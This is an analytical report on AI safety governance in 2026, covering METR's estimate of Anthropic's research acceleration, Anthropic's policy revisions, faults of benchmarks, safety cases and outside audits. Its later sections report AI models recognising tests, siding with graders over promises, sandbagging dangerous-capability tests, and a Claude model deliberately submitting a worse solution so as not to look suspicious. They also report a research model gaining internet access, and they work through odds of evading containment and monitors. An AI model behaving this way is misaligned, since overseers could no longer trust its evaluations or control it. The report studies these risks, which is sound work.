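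METR published its own estimate of Anthropic's progress at the same time, on 5 November. Its staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They used an index that combines many benchmark scores to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

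| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

If the index normally rises by 10 points a year, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it rises by 20. METR's main analysis puts the rise at 19 points, with a range from 15 to 28, so the data cannot show whether the company has reached the threshold. Anthropic's definition uses the fastest sustained progress it made before AI contributed much as the baseline, but METR warned that its own comparison period might have been unusually slow. If so, part of the apparent acceleration was a return to normal.

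METR also had to decide how much of the current acceleration came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent. In informal polls reported by Brinsa, Anthropic's employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. These estimates were a poor guide to AI's share of the acceleration, and METR gave them little weight. A researcher who can write an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for a training run, and the experiment may not lead anywhere.

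The public cannot check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers, which is a real concern when the evidence is about how to accelerate AI research. But the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement about a figure with very wide error bars.

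*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the assessment that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic agreed that it had met the threshold, but gave a different basis, in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as relying on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the prospectus, Anthropic said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

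Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card was about one model and the prospectus was about the direction of the company's research. Acting on an expectation also makes sense for this danger, since a company that waited for clear proof of runaway progress might have little time to respond. But by November, Anthropic was deciding the matter almost entirely by judgement, with benchmark scores as one input among several.

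The distinction between a model and a trend could affect whether Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report. The policy requires one if the report has significant redactions and covers a model that crosses the research threshold. It is unclear whether this requirement applies when the company says its progress has met the threshold but its newest released model has not. The policy also sets out security projects, closer monitoring of internal AI development and more tests of the models' behaviour, but it does not require a general pause.

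### Rewriting the commitments

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023. Several of the changes affected commitments that its models were about to test.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model able to copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically, only further testing | At the level first chosen, this ability would not require ASL-3 |
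| March 2025 | The company drops a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups |
| February 2026 | The strongest safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry | One company cannot keep the overall risk low by itself |
| April 2026 | "Doubling" refers to overall AI progress, not to researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
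| July 2026 | The threshold is not met if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes | It should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement |

The February change was the most important. Anthropic had previously committed not to train or release models unless it had adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation had not yet arisen.

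The argument has some force, because a pause by one company does little good if its rivals quickly build the same thing. But accepting it weakens the commitment most when competition is fiercest, which is when a company is most tempted to take risks. Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has a model past the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its leading competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Anthropic decides whether either condition is met.

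In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections, but only after confirming that the risks had changed and announcing the decision publicly. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

The April and July changes to Anthropic's research threshold are less clear evidence of a company changing its own standard to avoid meeting it. If the threshold had meant doubling researchers' productivity, the staff polls would have put Anthropic far above it, but a company can double its researchers' output without doubling its progress. The July revision did make the threshold harder to reach in one situation. It took effect a week before the date the August report covered, so it could have affected that report's conclusion. By November, though, Anthropic's overall progress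 had sped up, and the company said it had met the revised threshold.

### Did the thresholds bind anyone?

The thresholds arguably led companies to act and to publish things they would otherwise have kept quiet. Anthropic put ASL-3 in place before it had proof that Opus 4 needed it, and OpenAI stopped part of Astra's development. Without a threshold for AI doubling the pace of its research, Anthropic would have had much less reason to estimate that pace, or to tell the public in August that AI had not yet doubled it. Anthropic also gave METR access to internal data and let it publish criticism of the August report. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of AI companies, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, although he wanted fewer redactions.

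Yet Anthropic wrote the threshold, chose most of the evidence, decided when it had met the threshold and controlled what the public could see. Under its policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. A trust with a formal role in the company's governance can demand an outside review, but according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August report. METR did its review under a separate arrangement that let Anthropic refuse individual requests. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. According to Bot Mutiny, METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

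Nobody can know what these companies would have done without thresholds. Anthropic might have added biological safeguards anyway to protect its reputation, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to tell investors about a major risk. Anthropic publishes both the old and new wording of its framework, so critics can compare them. This differs from the military's handling of enemy strength in 1967, when officers removed whole categories from the total to keep it low.

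The thresholds seem to have worked best when the safeguards were affordable. Anthropic could still sell Opus 4 with filters, so it acted on a doubtful result. The research threshold might have required much more expensive action, and Anthropic had changed its strongest safeguards from requirements to recommendations before announcing that it had met that threshold. OpenAI's pause is evidence that a threshold can also interrupt development, although the pause covered only parts of the work on one model.

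Anthropic has acknowledged the problem of judging itself. It writes in the policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. On 2 December 2026, three weeks after saying it had met the research threshold, Anthropic still listed the July version as its current policy.

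## Benchmark scores as evidence for regulators

Anthropic wants third parties to judge developers' cases for safety. Those third parties would need evidence, and much of what developers publish consists of test scores. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks will help officials judge whether a high-risk system is accurate and secure enough, and whether a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk category.

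Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's own scientific service, reviewed about 110 studies from 2014 to 2024 and warned policymakers not to put too much trust in benchmarks. They chose studies whose main subject was the faults of benchmarks, so their review is a good guide to what can go wrong but can't show how often it does.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

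A benchmark turns an abstract quality into a task and a scoring rule. GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. A model is given word problems from school mathematics and gets a point for each final answer that exactly matches the correct one. An official who concludes from a high score that a model reasons well is assuming that school problems are a fair sample of reasoning. This is an assumption about the test's *construct validity*, the degree to which it measures the quality its makers say it measures.

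For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of concepts with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". Only 53 percent offered evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16 percent used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

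These figures are approximate, because when two experts read the same paper, their answers agreed only moderately. A disputed definition doesn't make a test bad, but an official who reads that a model scored 90 percent for harmlessness needs to know whose definition the test used.

Another way to check a benchmark is to compare its results with those of other benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. Donald Campbell, the psychologist who later warned about the corruption of social indicators, set out this method with Donald Fiske in 1959. Two tests of the same quality should rank people similarly, and more similarly than tests of different qualities do. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning and knowledge mostly ranked the models in similar orders, so similar that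 the researchers could hardly tell the two abilities apart, but safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked them differently.

BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, was one of the problem cases. A typical question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym, then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report for a new model, so an official who sees the score rise may mistake better reasoning for less prejudice.

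Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A company could therefore improve its refusal score by making its model too cautious to be useful. Desai and colleagues also found that two benchmarks were more likely to agree if both used an AI model to mark answers than if both claimed to measure the same thing.

Weak agreement doesn't prove that any one of these benchmarks is faulty, because safety may have several parts that vary independently. The researchers had no benchmark of proven validity to compare the others with. The team that studied the Hamlet Evaluation System in 1968 had the same problem.

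### Leaked questions and broken tasks

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, which can include a benchmark's questions and answers. This *leakage* raises scores even if nobody intended to cheat. In 2023, researchers tested GPT-4 on problems from a programming website. According to Eriksson and colleagues, the model regularly solved easy problems that the site posted before 5 September 2021, but none that it posted later.

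The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from public projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of how well models program. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting the scores. OpenAI had tested one of its own models, one of Anthropic's and one of Google's, and all three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks.

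OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that one of its older models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 tasks. Many of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions, for example because a programmer had not guessed the name that the check expected. The faulty tasks make up about 16 percent of the benchmark, so a programmer who failed them and solved every other task would score about 84 percent. The best models had reached 80.9 percent, but some of their points came from faulty tasks that they could pass only with information missing from the question. An official could not tell from the total score how much leakage had raised it or how much broken checks had lowered it.

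The research group Epoch AI found that scores on this benchmark depend as much on the software a developer builds around a model as on the model's ability. Two companies that report the same score may therefore have models of quite different ability.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 percent of these tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. A model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score about 70 percent, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. This is possible partly because some checks accepted incomplete work. OpenAI uses coding results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, so these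 faults could affect safety judgements as well as marketing.

### When the leading models all score alike

A benchmark is *saturated* when it can no longer separate the leading models, usually because they all score close to the maximum. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the best score with the fifth-best on 60 benchmarks. It classed 29 of them as highly saturated, meaning that the gap was small relative to the likely error in the scores.

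That total depends heavily on how they estimated the error. To prevent a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, they used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so a test with 1,000 questions counted as if it had about 32. They would class such a test as highly saturated if its top scores ranged from 88 to 92 percent, although by the ordinary formula a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. When they tried the ordinary formula, the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated hardly changed, but only 18 percent of them stayed in the same category. The finding that saturation is common is more reliable than the figure of 29.

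Keeping the questions secret did not seem to prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks kept their questions secret. Larger tests were less prone to saturation, probably because their scores contain less random error.

Saturation can be good news, because if every model passes a sound test, the models have probably learned to do the task. It is a problem for regulators when the ability being tested is dangerous, because a saturated test can no longer rule out that a model has that ability, as Anthropic found with its tests of autonomy.

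### Publishing the best of many attempts

When the leading models have similar scores, a company can gain several places in a ranking by choosing which result to publish. Chatbot Arena, an influential leaderboard, shows users two anonymous answers to the same question, asks which is better, and rates each model from its wins and losses. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied two million of these comparisons and found that the Arena had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

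To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model under different names. One copy got a rating of 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was due to chance. A company that published only the higher rating would have ranked above those four models without improving anything.

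Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised and had complained about how the Arena treated its models. They disclosed this, and the experiment with identical copies is convincing regardless of who ran it. They also found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on a closely related test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent but helped little on other tasks. This is close to what Goodhart described, because the measure improved much more than the quality it stood for.

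### A score near the line

Developers want high scores on leaderboards but may prefer low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, because a high score there can lead to expensive safeguards. Suppose a regulator treats a model as dangerous if it solves at least 50 percent of a certain kind of task, and a developer's model can solve 55 percent of all such tasks. The test uses 100 of them, drawn at random.

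The standard error is how far a score typically differs from the true value by chance. For a true score *s* on *n* tasks, it is approximately √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which here is √(0.55 × 0.45/100), or about five percentage points. The model's true score is only one standard error above the line, so its measured score will sometimes fall below the line by luck. If the developer repeats the test with new tasks, it can also choose which result to report.

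| Result the developer reports | Chance that a dangerous model appears safe |
|---|---|
| One run | 13% |
| The lowest of five runs | 51% |
| The average of five runs | 1% |

The chance that all five runs reach the line is only 0.8654<sup>5</sup>, or about 49 percent. In the other 51 percent of cases, the developer has at least one genuine score below the line that it can publish as reassurance. If the developer had to report the average of the five runs instead, that average would reach the line almost every time.

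If the regulator acted on the highest of the five runs, it would restrict many models that belong below the line, because a model that can solve only 45 percent of the tasks would reach the line more than 60 percent of the time. A single test with 1,000 tasks would work much better, because a model that can solve 55 percent of them would fall below the line less than once in a thousand attempts. But tests that involve people are often small, as Anthropic's trial of weapons planning was.

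These calculations account only for random variation in scores. Averaging more runs reduces that variation, but it doesn't correct errors caused by leaked questions or by a test that measures the wrong thing.

### From biology questions to a laboratory

Leading models outperform experts on several benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving. Regulators worry that a person with little training might use a model to do something dangerous, which also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether models help novices in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned half of its 153 participants to use the internet alone and the other half to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the biological safety filters switched off.

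The novices worked without human guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that modelled the steps in making a virus. The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks. The researchers had estimated this when planning the trial, and subject experts and people with a strong forecasting record predicted the result in a separate survey.

| Novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
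|---|---|---|
| Assumed in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only five people in the first group and four in the second succeeded. Both sets of forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, and they also underestimated how hard the work was for beginners.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, since it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-culture task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Across all tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

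The novices could use Claude Opus 4, which had raised scores for written plans about two and a half times in Anthropic's own trial. The tasks and volunteers differed, so the two ratios are not directly comparable, but it may be much easier for a model to improve a plan than to help someone carry one out. Heavier use of AI did not predict success at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often could not recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. A benchmark that puts expert-written questions directly to a model would not detect these problems. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of December 2023, fewer than 6 percent of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it.

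The trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much more capable. Developers released two newer models before the eight weeks were over, and the results came out six months after that. A regulator who waits for evidence this realistic will usually get it after companies have replaced the models tested.

### Tests that the model can recognise

An AI model can detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour in response, a problem with no close precedent in program budgeting. A missile performs the same whether or not an analyst is counting it. In Vietnam, officers reported enemy deaths that had not happened, and the Viet Cong could avoid battle, though they did so to preserve their forces rather than to change the body count. A school inspection is a closer comparison, since a pupil who behaves well in front of an inspector may not do so the next day.

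Anthropic acknowledges that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated. This matters most in tests for *scheming*, or pursuing some other goal while appearing to follow the developer's wishes. A scheming model would be especially likely to do well on a safety test it recognised. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of several companies' models.

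Researchers have found examples of models reasoning about tests and about graders, the automatic programs or evaluators that score their work in training or tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a choice between its user's wishes and its grader's as a test, and sided with the user. The paper also cites an Anthropic report about a Claude model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The researchers chose the GPT-5.5 example because it was striking, so it shows only that such reasoning can occur.

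There is less evidence about how often it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of a sample of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. Awareness alone does not mean the model changed its behaviour.

The main study, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether behaviour changed, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training. The researchers led some copies of each version to believe that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means while the company's leaders wanted honesty, and led other copies to believe the opposite. Each copy promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it could not finish its task without it.

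| Share of attempts in which the model broke its promise | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Later version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

An evaluator who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that training had made o3 more honest. The left-hand column suggests the opposite. If a model can detect that a test is checking for honesty, its score may reflect the conditions in which it behaves best. The later version would then do better on the test than the earlier one, although it was much less reliable when it inferred that the grader wanted something else.

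In a set of coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, although its strength varied from test to test. When the researchers left out the grader and set users' wishes, company leaders' wishes and a fictional EU law against one another, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to everyone.

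None of these versions had received safety training, and o3 is old by late 2026 standards, so the results don't show how often a model on sale today would break a promise. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as companies use more of this kind of training. They also warn that it may be hard to remove, because a model that follows its developer's intentions and one that follows its grader can behave identically during grading.

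A developer can also hide a model's ability on purpose. In a 2024 experiment that Eriksson and colleagues describe, researchers got GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while still scoring normally on harmless ones. A low score on such a test may mean that the model lacks the ability or only that it did not display it.

### Guiding research and certifying a model

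Benchmarks also have a strong record. Weidinger and colleagues, who think benchmarks are a poor basis for decisions about products, credit them with giving researchers shared goals. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested whether a decade of progress on ImageNet, a famous image-recognition benchmark, had been real. They assembled a new set of pictures in the same way as the original and tested existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order, so researchers who had used the benchmark to choose between methods had mostly chosen correctly.

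In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo uses this result to explain why people who argue about benchmarks often talk past each other. A researcher can use a benchmark as a compass to find out which of two methods is better, which requires only that the scores be in the right order. An official may want a certificate that a model is fit for use, so the level of the scores must also be right and must predict how the model will behave where people actually use it. Koyejo knows the faults of benchmarks well, having co-authored four of the critical studies in this section, those led by Desai, Akhtar, Singh and Weidinger.

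This distinction matters especially for thresholds, which depend on the level of a score. If a model scores 60 percent on a familiar test and 48 percent on a new one of the same kind, a researcher can still rank it correctly against other models. A regulator with a threshold of 50 percent would reach opposite conclusions from the two tests.

A benchmark needs checking even when it is used only to rank models. The ImageNet experiment showed that a ranking can stay the same on a new and harder set of questions. It did not test what happens when some developers have trained on the answers or published only their best attempts. On the Arena, the two identical copies of a model ended up several places apart.

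Mistakes also harm different people in research and in regulation. A research team that trusts a misleading score may waste a few weeks of training, but if an official approves a dangerous model, the people it harms had no part in the decision. Koyejo adds that a company can try a product on a small scale before committing to it, which a regulator usually can't do. Companies will also adapt to whatever standard the regulator writes. Certificates exist for products such as aircraft and medical devices, but Weidinger and colleagues note that developers design generative AI for an open-ended range of uses, which makes it hard to specify what a test should cover.

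How strong a regulator's evidence must be depends on the decision. A rough measure, such as a compute threshold, can be good enough to pick out models for a closer look, but a regulator would need much stronger evidence to declare a model safe. On a test of dangerous abilities, a high score is usually more informative than a low one. Leaked answers can make a model look more capable than it is, but a regulator can check for that with new questions. New questions are much less help in detecting a misleadingly low score, which can occur when a model recognises the test or its developer has trained it to fail.

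## Proposals to supplement or replace fixed thresholds

David Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that these faults do not justify giving up on test scores altogether. He accepts most of the criticisms, including leaked questions and scores with no clear meaning, but thinks that policymakers who ignore evaluations usually end up making policy without evidence, which is worse. "Even bad evaluations give some information", he writes, especially to people who understand what the test examined.

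He adds that a result is useful only if officials know exactly what the evaluators did, what the score implies about risk, and what anyone should do about it. Information has no value, in the formal sense, if it doesn't change anyone's actions. He calls the first two currently "a mess" and thinks the third is slowly improving as companies and governments write rules.

Manheim's defence holds when an official treats a score as one piece of evidence among several, but it is weaker when a score leads directly to a reward or an action, because a bad measure can then do more damage than no measure. Planners in Vietnam who used hamlet grades to choose bombing targets would often have done better without the grades. Most current proposals therefore keep the tests but would change who runs them, how long they last and what happens afterwards.

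### Testing after the purchase

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly bought an AI product under a licence forbidding any "test or review" of it. The parties removed the restriction in last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues want buyers to keep testing a system for as long as they use it, and argue that US federal agencies already have the legal power, and in many cases the duty, to do so.

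One proposal would create three levels of scrutiny. For every AI project, an agency would set performance measures and report on them each year. For systems that need closer attention, the vendor would also have to monitor quality during use and submit evidence to the agency, which a third party could check. The agency would reserve pilots and randomised trials for the highest-stakes projects.

A trial in Colorado illustrates what the top level can add. Researchers at Stanford's RegLab, where all three authors work, tested an AI tool that helps officials establish the facts in unemployment claims. The officials liked the tool, so a survey of their opinions would have supported buying it. But the trial found no time savings, which the researchers had expected. It suggested instead that the tool might make decisions more consistent across officials.

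The proposal's weakness is that agencies have had similar duties for decades and have often found ways around them. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 revived part of what Johnson had ordered in 1965, requiring agencies to set goals, measure results and report them. Because the results were linked to budgets, agencies learned to choose goals they could reliably meet. The Social Security Administration aimed to process disability claims in an average of 164 days in 2023, took 218, and relaxed its goal for 2025 to 215. The Department of Homeland Security reported beating its target on every measure of a system that picks out suspicious travellers and cargo. The measures included uptime and the value of drugs seized, but not how often the system flagged innocent people.

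The 2018 Evidence Act required agencies to plan studies of their important programs, but Congress left out a recommendation that would have let them spend a small share of program budgets on the work. The Treasury has more than 100,000 staff and fewer than five full-time evaluators. Supporters of a stronger law have since asked for a set-aside of 1 percent, which seems modest and would give a $50 million program $500,000 a year for evaluation. However, even a productive evaluation office can disappear when an administration changes, as did a central government unit that had completed more than 120 evaluations since 2015.

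In response to the complaint that testing slows innovation, Ho and colleagues argue that it makes vendors compete on results instead of marketing. This argument is plausible for a benefits tool, because a buyer can compare offices that use it with offices that don't. It is less helpful for the dangers that capability thresholds cover, because nobody can run a randomised trial of a biological attack. A regulator who waits to see how a dangerous model performs in use may also learn of the danger too late. Continuing evaluation is therefore a good supplement to those thresholds but cannot replace them.

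### Tests that expire

Continued testing is only useful if the tests remain valid. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay by Gasser and co-authors in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that AI is measured inside the industry being measured. The same competition shapes both the models and the tests, and developers study the tests to score well on them. A score can therefore rise without the model becoming safer.

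They draw a comparison with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran during the test. An AI model may learn to do something similar without anyone intending it.

Gasser and co-authors want overseers to keep checking whether each metric still measures what it was meant to. Warning signs include a benchmark that suddenly saturates and scores that rise without matching progress in real use. They would use several measures that can conflict, without combining them into one score, and involve evaluators with different incentives. Each evaluation framework would also have a sunset clause and would lapse unless someone showed that it still worked.

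Suppose a regulator gives two-year approval to a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests. Over those two years, the leading models' scores rise from 70 to 98 percent, but reports of misuse do not fall. Gasser and co-authors would have the regulator find out why the scores and the reports diverged before taking the usual step of writing harder questions. If attackers had switched to splitting a dangerous request into harmless pieces, harder questions of the old kind would not help.

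This would take a permanent staff able to investigate tests as well as models, which is a lot to ask of a unit like the Commission's team of 36. A sunset clause could also leave the regulator with no approved test, and a company that wanted to avoid testing would then benefit from every delay in agreeing on a new one.

The essay's claim that every measure must decay is too strong. The ImageNet benchmark still ranked image-recognition models in almost the right order after a decade of heavy use. The Volkswagen case isn't evidence against fixed limits either. The legal limit on emissions was reasonable, and researchers exposed the cheating by measuring exhaust on the road, where the software did not detect a test. Regulators could likewise take a second measurement that the company doesn't expect.

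Gasser and co-authors would also rather specify how decisions are made, including who takes part and what counts as evidence of harm, than set a target in advance. This makes it easier to drop a bad measure, but a company could hold every required meeting without changing anything.

### A written case for safety

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. The developer must explain why the evidence supports that conclusion. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to the most advanced models, and held that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release.

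On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents, known as safety cases, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its guidelines covered technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, and the pause was still in force. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had cited a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that the Astra model might meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

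By November the company had introduced safety cases and required reviews before a model moved from research to internal use and before its release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes some of the safeguards such a case could rely on. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

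Suppose a developer claims that a model in training is very unlikely to reach the internet unnoticed. Its tests suggest that the containment fails in 1 of every 100 serious attempts, and that the monitoring system misses 1 of every 20 escapes. If the two failures are independent, the model gets out unnoticed in 1 of every 2,000 attempts. But a model that can defeat the containment may also be good at avoiding the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the actual escapes, the model gets out unnoticed in 1 of every 200 attempts, which is ten times as often.

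A single test score would hide this problem, but a good safety case states the assumption of independence so that a reviewer can challenge it. The 1963 critic of the Pentagon's missile estimates could work out the odds of the worst case because the assumptions behind them were stated too. The developer still writes the argument and chooses the evidence, so a safety case can become a long rationalisation of a decision already made, which Kahn and Mann warned Air Force officers about. A safety case therefore needs a reviewer who gains something by finding the flaw. The armed services had that incentive when they checked the work of McNamara's analysts.

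OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unprecedented complexity. Safety cases also take time, and a company that pauses training during review may fall behind its competitors. They still need a threshold of some kind, because showing that a system is safe enough depends on specifying how much risk would be too much.

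### Outside auditors by the end of the year

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI published its guidelines, six companies signed an agreement with President Trump that included independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan that keeps the United States on a course of self-regulation. The agreement had no deadlines until early December, when the White House published dates for SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

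| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

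The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline in the table before an auditor has reported anything. The order of the dates is also awkward, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check, and those standards are the company's own.

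Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that without rules for the profession, careless auditors will undercut careful ones. Both come from people whose firms could gain from such rules. Schellman, which Avani Desai runs, sells accredited AI assurance. But the worry is reasonable, because an auditor who spends months looking for problems costs more and is less welcome than one who spends a week and finds none.

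Ho and colleagues cite an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there had to be audited, and each chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, even when the true level was higher. To test a remedy, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories reduced their pollution.

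The experiment is encouraging because it changed only the auditors' incentives, not the limit. AI auditing is harder because inspectors can measure smoke with an instrument but have no agreed way to measure a model's safety. Still, the White House agreement has each company hire its own auditor, the part of the old Indian arrangement that Duflo and colleagues replaced.

Some companies accept that voluntary audits are not enough. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. It also backed four California bills, including SB 813 on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

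### An institute modelled on RAND

Auditors can check whether a company follows a standard, but someone also has to work out whether the standard does any good. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026), Scott Wallsten, an economist who heads the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, says he thinks nobody yet knows how to do this. He proposes an independent research institute modelled partly on RAND. RAND and its associates took about fifteen years to develop ideas such as deterrence and second-strike capability, and he argues that AI policy has no comparable vocabulary.

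The institute would have about fourteen resident scholars and spend $12 million a year. Each year it would assess whether companies' safety frameworks had constrained them. It would also model competition between developers, prepare scenarios for regulators, and investigate why oversight systems failed. Wallsten would place it far from Washington and Brussels so that its scholars would be less tempted to please officials.

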